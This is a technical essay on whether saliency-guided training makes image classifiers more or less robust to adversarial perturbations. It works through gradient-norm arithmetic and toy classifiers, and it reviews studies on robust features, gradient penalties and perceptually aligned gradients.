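The following numbers are made up for illustration. Suppose three models have different loss gradients on a 784-pixel image. The dense gradient is 0.01 at every pixel. The other two are nonzero at only 49 pixels, and one has the same ℓ2 norm as the dense gradient while the other has the same ℓ1 norm. The ℓ2 budget is 2.8, which is the ℓ2 norm of a perturbation that shifts every pixel by 0.1.

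| Loss gradient | ℓ1 sum | ℓ2 length | Loss rise, ℓ∞ budget 0.1 | Loss rise, ℓ2 budget 2.8 | Loss rise, ten pixels changed by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense: 784 pixels at 0.01 | 7.84 | 0.28 | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.1 |
| Sparse, equal length: 49 pixels at 0.04 | 1.96 | 0.28 | 0.196 | 0.784 | 0.4 |
| Sparse, equal sum: 49 pixels at 0.16 | 7.84 | 1.12 | 0.784 | 3.136 | 1.6 |

If the gradient's length stays the same, concentrating it cuts the damage from an ℓ∞ attack to a quarter and quadruples the damage from a ten-pixel attack. If the sum of its absolute values stays the same instead, the ℓ∞ damage doesn't change and the ten-pixel damage is sixteen times as large. Whether such a model is easier to fool therefore depends on the attack, and on whether training removed sensitivity from the background or moved it onto the remaining pixels.

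An ℓ∞ attack becomes more effective only if the gradient at the 49 pixels grows more than sixteenfold, whereas any growth makes the ten-pixel attack more effective.

Results for linear classifiers are consistent with this. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, argue that the best defence against an attacker who tries to change as few features as possible is to make the weights as even as possible, while sparse weights work well against ℓ∞ noise. In their tests on spam and malicious PDF files, where attackers have this aim, the classifier trained for even weights was the most robust. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) likewise links sparse weights in linear models to accuracy under FGSM, but finds no apparent link to robustness measured by ℓ2 distance.

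A proof by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues gives some reason to expect the equal-length case. They show that, for many common architectures with random initial weights, the ℓ2 length of a score's gradient does not depend on the number of inputs. A network built for 49 pixels would therefore start with about the same gradient length as one built for 784. But the proof doesn't cover a network that has lost most of its inputs during training.

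In their trained CIFAR-10 networks, the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the gradient rose and fell together, so protection against one kind of attack also protected against the other. This may not hold for saliency-guided training, because the two norms stay proportional as long as the gradient keeps its shape, and this method is designed to change that shape.

### How much masking can remove

Saliency-guided training masks the pixels that contribute least to the ℓ1 sum. In the earlier 4-by-4 example, the absolute gradients of the score add up to 12.4, and the eight masked pixels contribute only 1.4 of that. If training removed their weights, the sum would fall by 11% and the ℓ∞ distance would rise from 0.081 to 0.091. A 13% rise in the other eight weights would bring the sum back to 12.4.

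If the gradients are noisier, the smaller half by absolute value accounts for a larger share of the sum of absolute values. That share is about 20% if the gradients follow a bell curve around zero. Even then, masking half the pixels has only a modest direct effect, which a 26% rise in the remaining gradients would cancel.

A large change in robustness, in either direction, would therefore have to come mainly from the pixels that training does not mask. This is possible in a convolutional network because it applies the same filters at every position. If the penalty makes a filter less sensitive to noise in the background, the filter also responds differently on the object. The ranking also varies from image to image, so a position left unmasked in one image may be masked in the next.

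To find out what happened in a given model, one can split each test image's ℓ1 sum into the parts from the top and bottom halves of the pixels, and compare both parts with the standard model's. Dividing each part by the gap between the two highest scores corrects for differences in confidence. The sum should use the gradient of that gap, as in the distance formula, not the gradient of the loss.

### The ranking can keep the brittle pixel

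Some pixels are better to keep than others with the same gradient, although the analysis so far has treated them as equally good. A classifier with only two pixels shows this. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) analyses a larger version of this setting.

Measure each pixel's brightness from mid-grey. In images of class A, each pixel equals its signal plus random noise, and in images of class B it equals minus its signal plus noise. If the noise is Gaussian and independent, the most accurate classifier is linear and gives each pixel the weight

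$$w_i = \frac{\text{signal}_i}{(\text{noise}_i)^2},$$

where the noise is measured by its standard deviation. This weight is also the gradient of the score, so it decides which pixel gets masked. Suppose one pixel has a strong but noisy signal and the other a weak but steady one:

| | Sturdy pixel | Brittle pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Noise | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Accuracy using this pixel alone | 84% | 69% |
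| Weight (gradient of the score) | 2 | 5 |

The brittle pixel has the larger gradient, so saliency-guided training masks the sturdy one. When the classifier uses both pixels, the ℓ∞ distance from the average image of class A to the decision boundary is (2 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.05)/(2 + 5) = 0.179. If training removes the sturdy pixel's weight altogether, that distance falls to 0.05, clean accuracy drops from 87% to 69%, and accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.1 drops from 69% to 31%.

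If the sturdy pixel's noise is 0.25 instead of 0.5, the weights become 8 and 5, and the ranking masks the brittle pixel. Now the distance rises from 0.327 to 0.5. Clean accuracy stays at about 98%, and accuracy under the same attack rises from 92% to 95%.

The signals are the same in both cases, but the outcome reverses because ranking pixels by gradient, by usefulness or by the shift needed to overturn them can give different orders. A pixel's gradient is its signal divided by the square of its noise, its usefulness depends on its signal divided by its noise, and the shift needed to overturn it equals its signal. In the example where ranking by gradient fails, it keeps the pixel that is less useful and easier to overturn.

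This example tests the ranking rule and does not predict what a trained network will do. In real training, dropping the more useful pixel would increase the classification loss, and the penalty would rarely reduce a weight to zero. Still, the rule itself does not favour robust pixels.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define the same distinction for features, where a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. The label $y$ is 1 or −1, and a feature is useful if $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive on average. It is robustly useful if this average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation within the budget for every image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the sturdy pixel's worst-case signal is still 0.4, but the brittle pixel's is −0.05, which points to the wrong class.

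To show that real images contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues slightly perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image so that a standard network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it as that class. The new training set looks mislabelled to a person. Guessing would classify 10% of ordinary test images correctly, but networks trained on this set classified 63.3% correctly when the new class was chosen at random and 43.7% when it depended on the original class in a fixed way.

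They also rebuilt the training images so that, as far as possible, only the features that an adversarially trained network uses remained useful. Standard training on those images produced a network with considerable robust accuracy, so changing the available features was enough to change robustness.

Standard training does not favor robust features, because any predictive feature can lower the loss, and the masking penalty does not favor them either. If a network relies heavily on a non-robust feature, the pixels involved probably have large gradients, so saliency-guided training does not mask them.

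Masking whole pixels might not separate robust from non-robust features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesizes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a saliency map that highlights the dog's face would look sensible even when the network relied on a detail of the face that an attacker can easily alter.

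Not everyone accepts the framework as a full explanation, and Ilyas and colleagues themselves acknowledge that vulnerability can have other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as natural ones, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial images use no non-robust features and instead exploit blind spots of one set of weights. For those images, the features a saliency-guided model has kept matter little.

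### Do large gradients mark the useful pixels?

The two-pixel example also raises the possibility that the ranking keeps the less informative pixels. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this on real networks. They ranked each image's pixels by the gradient of the predicted class's score and made two copies of the dataset, one with only the highest-ranked pixels and one with only the lowest-ranked. Then they trained a new network on each copy. Their measure, DiffROAR, is the accuracy on the high-gradient copy minus the accuracy on the low-gradient copy, so it is positive if the high-gradient pixels are more informative.

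For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever the copies kept less than 40% of the pixels, meaning that the low-gradient pixels were more informative. On Fashion-MNIST, a simple fully connected network's gradients did no better than a random ranking. The same kind of network was an exception on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where the difference was positive throughout. For adversarially trained networks, the high-gradient pixels were informative on all four datasets.

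Like ROAR, DiffROAR tests a retrained network rather than the original one, so Shah and colleagues also built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew which part of each image mattered. Each image stacks a handwritten 0 or 1 and a meaningless square pattern, with the digit randomly on the top or bottom. Standard networks classified 99.99% of the images correctly, and blacking out the pattern almost never changed their predictions. Yet their gradients highlighted the pattern as well as the digit. When the digit was always on top, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

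Shah and colleagues conclude that the gradient on one image "leaks" the locations of informative pixels in other images. They prove this for a simplified dataset in which each image has the signal in one of several blocks of pixels. For a very wide network with one hidden layer, there is a maximum-margin classifier whose loss gradient is equally large on every block that contains the signal in some image, and zero on the rest.

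This leakage is a weakness because an attacker can write a false signal into the empty places, and saliency-guided training might not fix it. In the experiment with ten single-pixel blocks, five blocks could contain the signal. Masking 50% of the pixels would select exactly the five that the network already ignores, so the penalty would probably be close to zero. With a larger fraction, training would also have to mask some of the other five, which have equal gradients, and would often mask the one with the signal. An adversarially trained network did single out the pixel with the signal.

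These results make the initial pixel ranking in fine-tuning less trustworthy, because fine-tuning starts from a standard network. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning may begin by masking the more informative pixels. But Shah and colleagues did not test saliency-guided networks, whose rankings may improve as training proceeds. Running DiffROAR on such a network would show whether they do.

### Why the method might hurt

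Karkehabadi conjectures, partly from looking at the perturbed images, that attacks target the highlighted object. *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) offers some support because it reports that, late in training, perturbations coincide with the pixels that distinguish the classes. But it uses this observation to make networks more robust, so the overlap alone doesn't imply that a network is easier to fool.

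The explanation as stated doesn't fit FGSM, which changes every pixel with a nonzero gradient by the same amount, so a larger gradient on the object does not produce a larger perturbation there. If saliency-guided training makes more background gradients exactly zero, the perturbation will look concentrated on the object, but only because the attack no longer changes those background pixels. The total damage could even be smaller.

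The argument is stronger when stated as damage per pixel. With an ℓ∞ budget, pixel $i$ adds $\varepsilon |g_i|$ to the loss, so a larger gradient on the object makes the same shift there more harmful. The model becomes easier to fool if the increase on the object outweighs the reduction in the background, relative to the gap between the scores. One can check this by running the attack once on the high-gradient half of the pixels and once on the rest, then comparing the increases in loss with those of the standard model.

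Relying on fewer pixels could also make a classifier easier to fool by reducing redundancy. In the table of three gradients, an attacker who can change each pixel by 1 needs to change 40 pixels to raise the loss by 0.4 in the dense case, 10 in the equal-length case and 3 in the equal-sum case. Demontis and colleagues make the same argument for spreading weights evenly.

Redundancy helps less directly against ℓ∞ attacks. Suppose $n$ pixels have the same signal and the same weight. The ℓ2 distance from a class average to the boundary is then $\sqrt{n}$ times the signal, but the ℓ∞ distance equals the signal however many pixels there are. Extra pixels still help by averaging out noise. With a signal of 0.3, noise of 0.5 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, going from sixteen such pixels to four lowers robust accuracy from 95% to 79% and clean accuracy from 99% to 88%. Saliency-guided models have lost at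 most 1.7 points of clean accuracy in the comparisons above, so they probably haven't lost redundancy on this scale, though on an easy dataset such as MNIST they could lose some with little effect on clean accuracy.

### Why the method might help

Guesmi and colleagues attribute the benefit to suppressing irrelevant features and "shortcut" features, which predict the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. They observe that irrelevant features typically have gradients close to zero. If so, these features add almost nothing to the ℓ1 sum, and suppressing them gains little. Their explanation is stronger for networks with noisy gradients, where many irrelevant pixels have small but not negligible gradients.

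Shortcuts are a harder case because a shortcut that the network uses, such as the hummingbird feeder, will usually have a large gradient, so saliency-guided training won't mask it. Guesmi and colleagues also describe earlier work in which adversarial training was supposed to remove the shortcuts and saliency guidance was supposed to remove only the irrelevant features. That division seems more plausible. Their own experiments compare whole training methods and don't test either mechanism separately.

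The benefit could also come from the random values, which make masking a form of training with noise. But training on random changes may do little against changes chosen by an attacker, as in the MNIST experiment of Goodfellow and colleagues. For example, a two-class linear model might have 392 masked pixels on a uniform background, half with a score gradient of 0.01 and half with −0.01. Replacing all of them with random values from the full brightness range typically changes the score by about 0.06, and the average KL penalty is at most 0.0004. Even with a penalty this close to zero, an attacker can change the score by 0.39 by shifting each of the same pixels by only 0.1.

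*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) shows that if the decision boundary is not too curved, random noise must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the worst-case perturbation to change the answer, where $d$ is the number of inputs. This factor is 28 for MNIST and about 55 for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 inputs when each colour channel counts separately. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) found a factor of at least 15 in a simpler example with a linear classifier and 2,500 inputs. A network can therefore pass the masking test and still be very easy to attack.

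The random-masking control can test the noise explanation. If the gain in robustness comes from noise, the control might even gain more than the saliency-guided model, because random masking also covers pixels with large gradients, and reducing large gradients lowers the ℓ1 sum faster.

### Where the forecast can fail

All these predictions use the gradient at the original image, but a network's gradient can change within the perturbation budget. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that higher-order terms may dominate for perturbations of finite size, though these terms did not dominate in their experiments. On MNIST, where budgets reach 0.25 or more, the gradient at the original image may be a poor predictor of where the attack ends up.

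Curvature also weakens the link between the penalty and the gradient. Replacing a pixel with a random value measures the effect of a large change, while the gradient describes the effect of a tiny one. Suppose one pixel contributes $0.05 \sin(100x)$ to the score, where $x$ is its brightness. No replacement can change the score by more than 0.1, so the penalty stays small, but the slope can be as large as 5. A shift of only 0.016 can change the score by about 0.05. Trained networks are unlikely to be this wavy, but a low penalty doesn't rule out steep gradients at the image itself.

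Conversely, a network may have small gradients at the image but large ones a short distance away. Its gradients at the image then make it look more robust than it is.

One can detect both problems by running PGD at several budgets and plotting the loss rise against $\varepsilon \|g\|_1$. The two should agree at very small budgets, and if they don't, the most likely cause is a bug in the attack or in the gradient computation. The forecast is useful only up to the budget where they diverge, which may differ between the standard and the saliency-guided model.

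## What a clean saliency map says about robustness

Looking at a saliency map is quicker than measuring gradients or running attacks, so a clean map would be a convenient sign that a model is hard to fool. Good evidence shows that robust networks tend to have clean maps. But saliency-guided training relies on the converse, that cleaning up a network's maps makes it more robust. The evidence for this is thinner, and it comes from training methods that differ from saliency-guided training in important ways.

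Researchers use "clean" for several different properties of a saliency map, which causes some of the confusion. The map may resemble the image. It may be sparse, meaning that a few pixels have large gradients and the rest are close to zero, and this is the property that saliency-guided training encourages. Or the gradient may be perceptually aligned, meaning that changing the image in the gradient's direction adds features that people associate with the target class. A map can have one of these properties without another. For example, a gradient that copied a bright photograph exactly would resemble it perfectly but would not be sparse.

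### Robust networks and maps that resemble the image

Etmann and colleagues measure resemblance by the alignment between an image $x$ and the gradient of $\Psi$, the score of the predicted class:

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla \Psi(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla \Psi(x)\|_2}.$$

For a linear two-class classifier without a constant term, the length of the image's projection onto the gradient is exactly the ℓ2 distance from the image to the decision boundary. So at a given image, the more closely the gradient resembles the image, the more robust the classifier is, and it is most robust when the gradient is a multiple of the image.

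Adding a constant breaks this equality. In the four-pixel example, the weighted sum of the pixels is 1.0 and the gradient has length 3.67, so the alignment is 0.272. The ℓ2 distance is half that, 0.136, because the constant of −0.5 lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.5. If the constant were −0.9, the saliency map and the alignment would stay the same, but the distance would fall to 0.027.

Etmann and colleagues point out that alignment also depends on how one encodes brightness. If we measure the same four pixels from mid-grey instead of black, the constant happens to become zero and the alignment drops to 0.136, which now equals the distance. Neither the classifier nor the picture has changed. On MNIST, black pixels also add nothing to the numerator, whatever the map shows there, because their value is 0.

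For networks with ReLU units, Etmann and colleagues prove that each score splits exactly into two parts:

$$\Psi(x) = \langle x, \nabla_x \Psi(x)\rangle + \langle b, \nabla_b \Psi(x)\rangle,$$

where $b$ collects all the constants inside the network. One can apply this split to the gap between the predicted class's score and that of its nearest rival. If $g$ is the gradient of the gap and $\beta$ is the part due to the constants, the ℓ2 version of the distance estimate is at most the alignment of the gap plus $|\beta|/\|g\|_2$. By the same reasoning, it is at least the alignment minus that term. So alignment pins down the distance only when the constants contribute little. An ordinary saliency map is looser evidence still, because it shows the gradient of one score and not of the gap.

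To test this on real networks, Etmann and colleagues trained 16 models on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at several strengths of a penalty on the loss gradient. They ran three ℓ2 attacks, including PGD and Carlini-Wagner, on 1,000 images per model. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the median distance to the boundary. On MNIST, it rose, then levelled off at about the point where the constants began to account for more than half of the score gap.

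Within a single MNIST model, the better-aligned images were also the more robust ones, but within a single ImageNet model there was no visible correlation. A clear map for one photograph is therefore weak evidence that the photograph is hard to perturb, even if the link holds on average across models. All the models were trained with the same penalty, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when something else makes the maps clearer.

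Other routes to robustness also produce clean gradients. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found perceptually aligned gradients under randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its answers over many noisy copies of the image. Lunk and colleagues also cite early observations by Kim and colleagues (2019) that the saliency maps of adversarially trained models match perceptually relevant features.

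*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) attributes the effect to off-manifold robustness, which is insensitivity to changes that take an image away from the set of realistic images. If a network ignores such changes, its remaining gradient points towards other realistic images. The paper also distinguishes weak, "Bayes-aligned" and excessive robustness, which affect alignment and accuracy differently, so making a network more robust does not always make its saliency map cleaner.

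### Why ℓ∞ adversarial training gives sparse maps

Sparsity has a different explanation, which a small example illustrates. Two pixels, measured from mid-grey, have the values (0.2, 0.1) in every image of class A and (−0.2, −0.1) in every image of class B. For each image, the three linear classifiers below produce the same score, so their accuracy and loss on clean images are identical. The Hoyer sparsity in the table runs from 0, when all pixels have gradients of equal size, to 1, when only one pixel has a nonzero gradient.

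| Weights | Hoyer sparsity | ℓ1 norm | ℓ2 norm | ℓ∞ distance to boundary | ℓ2 distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| (0.8, 0.4) | 0.18 | 1.2 | 0.89 | 0.167 | 0.224 |
| (0, 2) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

By the dual-norm rule, an ℓ∞ attacker does damage in proportion to the ℓ1 norm. Training against such an attacker therefore favours the sparse vector (1, 0), while training against an ℓ2 attacker favours (0.8, 0.4).

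Lunk and colleagues prove something similar for two-layer ReLU networks that separate two classes. Their training objective adds two terms to the ordinary loss. The first is $\varepsilon$ times a measure of how far an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can push the output in the wrong direction. The second is $\lambda$ times weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. They let the number of training images and the number of neurons go to infinity while $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ shrink to zero. The budget must not shrink too fast, and the ratio $\lambda/\varepsilon$ must approach a positive, finite number $\alpha$ (unrelated to the alignment above). For example, with $n$ images and $n$ neurons, $\varepsilon = \lambda = n^{-1/3}$ meets these conditions.

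In this limit, some subsequence of the trained networks converges to a classifier $f$ with the lowest achievable expected loss. Among all such classifiers, it minimises

$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1 \, d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal{B}},$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of the images and the second term, the Barron semi-norm, measures the complexity of $f$. The first term is the average ℓ1 norm of the output gradient, and penalties of this kind are well known to favour sparse solutions. If the attacker has an ℓ2 budget instead, the first term becomes the average ℓ2 norm, which has no such preference.

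The proof assumes that the loss does not change too abruptly with the output, that a constant answer is clearly worse than the best classifier, that the class densities are continuous, and that images are possible everywhere in the region considered. It also assumes that a best classifier of finite complexity exists. The objective matches adversarial training exactly only for particular losses, which do not include cross-entropy, the usual choice.

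The selection also matters only where several classifiers are equally good. At an image that could belong to either class, exactly one score minimises the expected cross-entropy loss, so there is nothing to select. Lunk and colleagues illustrate the theorem on two-dimensional data with a central square where both labels are equally likely. For networks trained on real photographs, their experiments are probably better evidence than the limit.

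They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds per setting and examined published ResNet-50 models for ImageNet. On both datasets, models trained with a larger ℓ∞ budget had sparser gradients. Even a small budget, which barely reduced clean accuracy, made the gradients' ℓ1 norm much smaller. Most gradients were extremely close to zero, but few were exactly zero. They also measured Hoyer sparsity in two-layer networks that distinguished frogs from ships. It was about 0.12 after standard training, with or without weight decay, 0.20 after adversarial training, and 0.22 with the objective from the theorem.

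Two further experiments on CIFAR-10 bear more directly on saliency-guided training. Stronger weight decay did not make the networks more robust and hardly changed the Hoyer sparsity. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget made the networks more robust and lowered the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. But the Hoyer sparsity stayed about the same and fell slightly as the budget grew, so a network can become more robust without its maps becoming sparser.

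The theorem doesn't rule out a sparse map without robustness either, because it describes what a robust training objective selects, and other objectives can also lead to sparse maps. The classifier with weights (0, 2) has a map as sparse as the best classifier's, but it is the easiest of the three to fool. If the second weight were larger when saliency-guided training ranked the pixels, the method would mask the first pixel and push the model towards that classifier.

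Hoyer sparsity doesn't change when a gradient is multiplied by a constant. In the earlier table of three gradients on a 784-pixel image, both sparse gradients have a Hoyer sparsity of 0.78 and the dense one has 0. Yet an ℓ∞ attack can do the same damage with the dense gradient as with the sparse one that has an equal sum. Saliency maps usually hide the scale too, because most plotting code stretches each map to the full brightness range.

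### Making the gradients smaller

Experiments that change the gradients directly and then measure robustness come closer to the question. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, added the squared ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient to the training loss:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_2^2.$$

They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST (images of letters) and compared them with ordinary, adversarially trained and distilled networks. Distillation, which some researchers had proposed as a defence, here means training a second network on the softened outputs of the first. The attacks were FGSM, a targeted version of FGSM, and JSMA, which changes a few pixels, picking those that most increase the probability of a chosen wrong class.

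At large perturbation budgets, the penalised networks were the most resistant to FGSM images made for other networks. Adversarially trained networks were sometimes slightly better at budgets up to 0.3, the budget used in their training. But Ross and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that the penalised networks seemed vulnerable to white-box attacks, which are what the dispute over saliency-guided training is about.

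They judged accuracy uninformative for JSMA and the repeated version of targeted FGSM because some perturbed images really did look like the wrong class, so they showed perturbed images to 11 people instead. On MNIST, people took the image for the attacker's target in 16.4% of cases when the attack was on a penalised network and 2.0% when it was on an ordinary one. On SVHN, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. People also found the penalised networks' mistakes more reasonable, but with so few participants, the differences were not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p-values of 0.07 and 0.08). The claim that the gradients themselves became easier to interpret is based on visual inspection.

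Later tests with stronger attacks support a modest version of the robustness claim. Etmann and colleagues found that this same penalty made networks harder to fool with PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' results with gradient penalties also support this version of the claim.

None of this shows that clean maps protect a model, because the cleaner map may just be a side effect of the penalty. The penalty shrinks the loss gradient, which limits the effect of a small perturbation however the map looks. Ross and Doshi-Velez warn that explanation methods that smooth the gradients afterwards may hide a real sensitivity to background pixels, so a comparison of saliency-guided and standard models should use the plain gradients.

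### Training the gradients to match a target

One can separate the look of the gradient from its size by training a network to reproduce particular maps. Noack, Ahern and colleagues did this in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) by adding two loss terms. One rewards a small angle between the gradient of the true class's score and a target map, and the other penalises the gradient's length. They made the main targets from an adversarially trained network by averaging its gradients over 50 noisy copies of each image and setting the weakest values to zero.

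Their most informative experiments are the controls. One used targets from a standard network, with the same averaging and zeroing. Another used the robust network's targets with their pixels randomly shuffled. A third used no targets and only shrank the gradients of all the class scores. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 under PGD with 40 steps.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
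|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.00% | 0.74% | 0.01% |
| Shrinking gradients only | 85.41% | 32.27% | 2.51% |
| Targets from a standard network | 84.39% | 28.00% | 1.84% |
| Targets from a robust network, shuffled | 85.70% | 29.19% | 1.87% |
| Targets from a robust network | 85.69% | 46.64% | 14.25% |
| Adversarial training (ℓ2, 80/255) | 90.34% | 59.43% | 25.37% |

At the smaller budget, meaningless shuffled targets gave 62% of the gain from real targets. Noack and colleagues attribute this to the smaller gradients. At the larger budget, shuffled targets gave only 13% of the gain, so the content of the target mattered much more.

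Sparsity can't explain the difference, since shuffling a target doesn't change how sparse it is. The networks did find shuffled targets harder to match, though, so their own gradients may have been less sparse. Gradient size can't explain it either. In a separate MNIST experiment, Noack and colleagues shuffled between 10% and 100% of the pixels. Robust accuracy fell as they shuffled more, even though the gradients got smaller.

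The targets from the standard network are the closest match to saliency-guided training, which also relies on the rankings of a network without adversarial training. They did slightly worse than the shuffled targets. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Noack and colleagues tuned the weights of the extra loss terms on the robust network's plain gradients and reused them for the other targets. Still, the result suggests that the useful information came from the robust network. The method may therefore partly copy robustness that adversarial training had already produced, though averaging the gradients over noisy copies usually improved on the plain ones. Noack and colleagues say the method is not a practical defence, because it requires a network that is already robust.

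The absolute figures may also be somewhat too high, because they are averages over three random starts of the attack. Under a stricter test, an image counts as robust only if the attack fails from every start.

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, removed the robust network from the procedure. Their extra loss term acts only on the direction of the gradient of each class score. The simplest target for a class is the direction from the current image towards an arbitrary training image of that class. The most elaborate targets come from a diffusion model, an image generator that learns which changes make a noisy image more realistic. Each of these targets is the direction towards realistic images of a given class minus the direction towards realistic images in general, which leaves a direction specific to that class.

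They evaluated the networks with AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks that needs no tuning and is a stricter test than the ones in the earlier studies. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results:

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18 | One image per class as target | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| ResNet-18 | Diffusion model as target | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
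| ResNet-18 | Adversarial training (ℓ∞) | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |
| Vision transformer | Standard | 80.51% | 0.87% | 0.01% |
| Vision transformer | One image per class as target | 78.06% | 15.47% | 0.21% |
| Vision transformer | Diffusion model as target | 85.75% | 61.02% | 22.1% |
| Vision transformer | Adversarial training (ℓ∞) | 62.20% | 42.80% | 24.62% |

This is the best evidence that changing the gradients can make a network robust without training on perturbed images. The result also held on STL, a small set of larger photographs, where the diffusion targets gave 43.53% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of 4/255, compared with 28.30% for ℓ∞ adversarial training. Increasing the weight on the extra loss term improved both gradient alignment and robustness. The gains were weaker against ℓ∞ attacks, especially for the simple targets on the transformer, and at 16/255 the accuracy of the ResNet-18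 with diffusion targets fell to 1.92%.

A linear classifier shows why the gradient's direction matters. Suppose its boundary passes halfway between the average images of two classes. The ℓ2 distance from either average to the boundary is largest when the gradient points straight from one average to the other. Any perpendicular component makes the gradient longer without helping to separate the averages, so an attacker can exploit it. This argument concerns ℓ2 distance, and Ganz and colleagues suspect that their networks did better against ℓ2 attacks because their loss term measures angles in Euclidean space.

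But these gradients are not clean in the sense that saliency-guided training aims for. The simple targets are dense because two photographs differ at almost every pixel. These targets are useful because they give the sign and relative size of the change at each pixel, but a saliency map discards the sign. Two models can therefore have identical saliency maps even though one model's gradient points towards images of another class and the other's has the wrong sign at half the pixels.

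### Clean maps without any change in the predictions

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) show in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function to every class score changes a model's saliency maps but not its loss gradient. This is a reason to doubt that clean maps indicate robustness, because one could clean up the maps this way and every attack based on the loss would still work exactly as well as before.

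Whether this objection applies to saliency-guided training depends on how an implementation ranks the pixels. The KL penalty and the classification loss both depend on probabilities, so adding the same function to every score does not directly change either one. If the implementation also ranks pixels by the gradient of a probability, the added function has no effect on the training objective. The objective then does not force maps computed from the scores to become clean. They may well become clean anyway, but a noisy one would not prove that the training had failed.

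If the implementation ranks pixels by the gradient of a class score, adding the same function to every class score can change which pixels get masked. In the four-pixel classifier, the score for A has the gradient (3, −2, 0.5, −0.5), and we can set the score for B to zero. Subtracting three times the first pixel's brightness from both scores changes the gradient for A to (0, −2, 0.5, −0.5), so the most influential pixel looks blank on the map. The probabilities and the best attack stay the same, but saliency-guided training would now mask that pixel, and the penalty would push the model to ignore it.

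This shows only what could happen. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why ordinary networks have such structured gradients when nothing requires it. They hypothesize that the scores also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100 to make this implicit model better or worse. Improving it made the gradients more informative, and worsening it made them less so. But the network with the less informative gradients was more accurate, at 74.87% against 72.20%, so the quality of the maps was a poor guide to accuracy.

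The ambiguity is easy to avoid by ranking pixels and drawing maps with the gradient of the difference between the two highest scores. Adding the same function to every score doesn't change this gradient. The loss gradient has the same advantage, but Srinivas and Fleuret note that noise can dominate it when the model is very confident.

Another reason the loss gradient isn't fully reliable is that adding a tiny, rapid ripple to the loss can change its gradient enormously while hardly changing its value, as Srinivas and Fleuret show. The effect is like that of the wavy pixel in the earlier example. Unlike a shared function, a ripple also misleads an attacker who follows the gradient.

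They also used each model's maps to remove pixels from the images given to one fixed standard network, so that differences in the models' own tolerance of damaged images couldn't distort the comparison. The same test would show whether saliency-guided maps find generally useful pixels or only those that the saliency-guided model itself uses.

### How saliency-guided training differs from these methods

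The methods that made networks more robust by changing their gradients either shrank the gradients or trained them to point in a particular direction. Saliency-guided training does neither directly, because its penalty doesn't limit large gradients or favor a sign for them. The positive results of Ross and Doshi-Velez, Noack and colleagues, and Ganz and colleagues therefore may not apply to it, but they also don't show that it makes a model easier to fool.

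The saliency-guided ResNet-18 models lost little clean accuracy, which makes a large gain in ℓ∞ robustness unlikely but doesn't exclude it. Their losses were between 0.5 and 1.7 points. In the CIFAR-10 ResNet experiments of Noack and colleagues and of Ganz and colleagues, every model with substantial robustness lost more than four points, and most lost about ten or more. The vision transformer of Ganz and colleagues gained both accuracy and robustness, although its standard version had poor accuracy.

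Shuffling the targets is similar to the random-masking control, since both keep the general effect of the extra loss term but destroy the information about which pixels matter. The shuffled-target result suggests that random masking might reproduce a good part of whatever effect saliency-guided training has on robustness, and that how much it reproduces could depend on the budget. The two methods would be worth comparing at several budgets, because at 4/255 alone, Noack and colleagues would have seen mostly the effect of smaller gradients.

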